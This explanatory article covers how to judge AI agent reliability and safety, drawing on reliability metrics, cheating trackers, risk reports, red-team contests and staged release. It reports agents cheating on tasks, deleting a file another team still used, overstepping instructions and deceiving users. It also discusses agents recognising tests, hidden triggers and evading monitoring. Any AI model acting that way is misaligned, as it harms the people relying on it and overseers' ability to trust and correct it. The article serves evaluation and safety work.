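Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Since an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score, the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

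Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years. The tests were GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA.

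Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but some still failed when a request was reworded. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately on average, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at distinguishing their own successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. A company that plans to have people review only the tasks an agent is unsure about should test this ability first.

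These are useful findings about frequent unreliability. But a failure that occurs once in a million runs has only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of appearing in 825 runs, the total from running each GAIA task five times. Even if the tester knew that every task failed once in a million runs, outcome consistency would still be 0.999996.

Low scores on these metrics can justify rejecting an agent, but Rabanser and colleagues warn against treating high scores as sufficient for deployment. They suggest that a company could require minimum scores before moving an agent from a pilot to full use, with stricter requirements when no person checks its work. They point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

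### What 25 scenarios support

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes scenarios set in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

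The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large to be chance. Even if each scenario counted as a single observation, the margin of error for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be about 19 percentage points, which would still put its rate above 40%. Differences near the top are less certain. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%, so adding one scenario could easily change the order of the best few agents. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, just short of Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%.

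A perfect score would also be weak evidence. If an agent never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from a larger set, up to 11% of that set could still make it cheat. And Gray Swan wrote its scenarios instead of drawing them from real use. It keeps them private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means buyers can't check whether the scenarios resemble their own tasks.

A company can reasonably use the tracker to choose between two models whose results are far apart, but not to estimate how often a model will cheat in the company's own work. It should also check the results for the hazard that matters to it. For example, Google's newest models were among the strongest in the tracker's tests of hidden instructions in files and web pages, according to Faisal. Choosing a model that cheats and telling it not to is also unsafe, because even the strictest instructions that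 Kouremetis tried only cut the rate of attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, and four of the 22 models cheated more when told not to.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe by running 25 scenarios, or even 25 million. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead gives a structured argument about the company's models. The part on misalignment, meaning harmful aims or tendencies that the developer did not intend, has eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they could not do much harm unnoticed, that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

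In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

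It matters a great deal which claim supports the conclusion. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims, to be capable enough and to get past the safeguards, and that each has a 10% chance. If they are independent, the risk is one in 1,000. A reviewer who accepts the 10% for capability but thinks the other two could be 50% gets 2.5%. If the next model is almost certainly capable enough, the reviewer's figure rises to about 25%, although nothing has changed in its aims or the safeguards. (All these numbers are invented, and a more capable model would probably also be better at getting past safeguards.)

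Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes the result weaker evidence. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that the risk is high, and the methods always report low risk when the risk is low. If they would also miss a high risk 90% of the time, a report of low risk reduces the reader's belief only to about 18%. If they would miss it only 10% of the time, the belief falls to about 2%. Readers should ask how likely the methods behind any reassuring report were to reveal a problem.

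METR describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions.

The argument from limited capability was already weakening. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low", and that models now do so well on its best task-based tests of AI research ability that the tests no longer show their limits. METR had much more access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low but said it was plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company relying on this argument therefore needs a new assessment for each more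 capable model.

### Which evidence should count most

Specialists in software reliability, such as Littlewood and Strigini, ask for failure rates from realistic operation. A sampled rate is the only kind of evidence that a company can multiply by the cost of a failure, and it includes failures that nobody imagined. However, sampling cannot establish very small rates, and the result can be badly wrong if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its argument.

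Professional red-teamers give more weight to deliberate searches for failures than to random tests, because real attackers will search too. In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave, and 62,000 succeeded. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt was 0.3% against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least. At 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about three times on average. But these rates depend on who took part, and a search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on p, the probability of failure.

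Tests and searches may never find a well-hidden trigger, which is a reason to analyse a network's internals. The Alignment Research Center has methods for this, but so far they work mainly on small or random networks, so no company can base a deployment decision on them yet.

If an agent's failures are ordinary ones whose harm has been estimated, and nobody is trying to make it fail, the failure rate in random tests should decide whether to deploy it, unless a search for failures has found a severe one that users will probably run into. If the agent reads web pages or strangers' emails, the failures found by searching should count for more, because an attacker can make a rare failure common. If the concern is a catastrophe caused by a capable model, none of these kinds of evidence is currently strong enough, so the remaining option is to limit what the model can do.

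### Staged release

A company can collect better evidence by releasing the agent to a few users first and expanding only if the results are good. This is random testing on the real input distribution. If the agent that passed 30,000 test episodes then handles 300,000 real tasks without a failure, the limit on p falls to one in 100,000. This limit needs no correction for differences between test and use, as long as later users resemble the early ones.

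The company should write down a stopping rule before testing starts, because each failure will be easy to explain away afterwards. Suppose it tolerates one minor failure in 100,000 tasks, runs 100,000 tasks in the first stage, and decides to stop at the third failure. An agent that fails exactly at the tolerated rate then has an 8% chance of being stopped needlessly. An agent that fails ten times as often has a 99.7% chance of being stopped, but one that fails three times as often has only a 58% chance, so the rule is reliable only for agents that fail far more often than tolerated. For an expensive failure, the company should stop at the first one.

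Stopping at the first failure limits the loss to that failure plus any that happen before somebody notices. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, handles 100,000 tasks a day and nobody notices for a week, it will cause about 70 failures. At 1,000 tasks a day, it would cause fewer than one on average. This difference is the main reason to keep the early stages of deployment small.

The decision to deploy then depends on the monitoring. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived their users. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if developers had applied it. However, an agent that did hide the evidence would be less likely to appear in such a collection. Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing.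 The blog post on Anthropic's report mentions a gap in one of its safety classifiers that lasted eleven months. A company should occasionally plant harmless failures in the live system and check that they raise an alarm.

The count of clean tasks also has to restart when the agent changes. If a company installs a new model every month and handles 100,000 tasks a month, it can't support a failure-rate limit below three in 100,000 without assuming that the new model behaves like the old one.

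Staged release does not suit a failure that must never happen, because the stopping rule takes effect only after the first failure. One partial solution is to have the agent propose actions while people carry them out. A proposal to delete live data then counts as a failure but does no damage. However, the agent may behave differently once its own actions take effect, and this method does not reduce the number of episodes needed. To have less than a 1% chance of any failure in 10 million tasks, p must be below one in a billion, and showing that would take 3 billion proposals without a failure. A company that cannot accept a single such failure has to make it impossible by withholding the permission the agent would need to cause it, or else not use the agent for that job.
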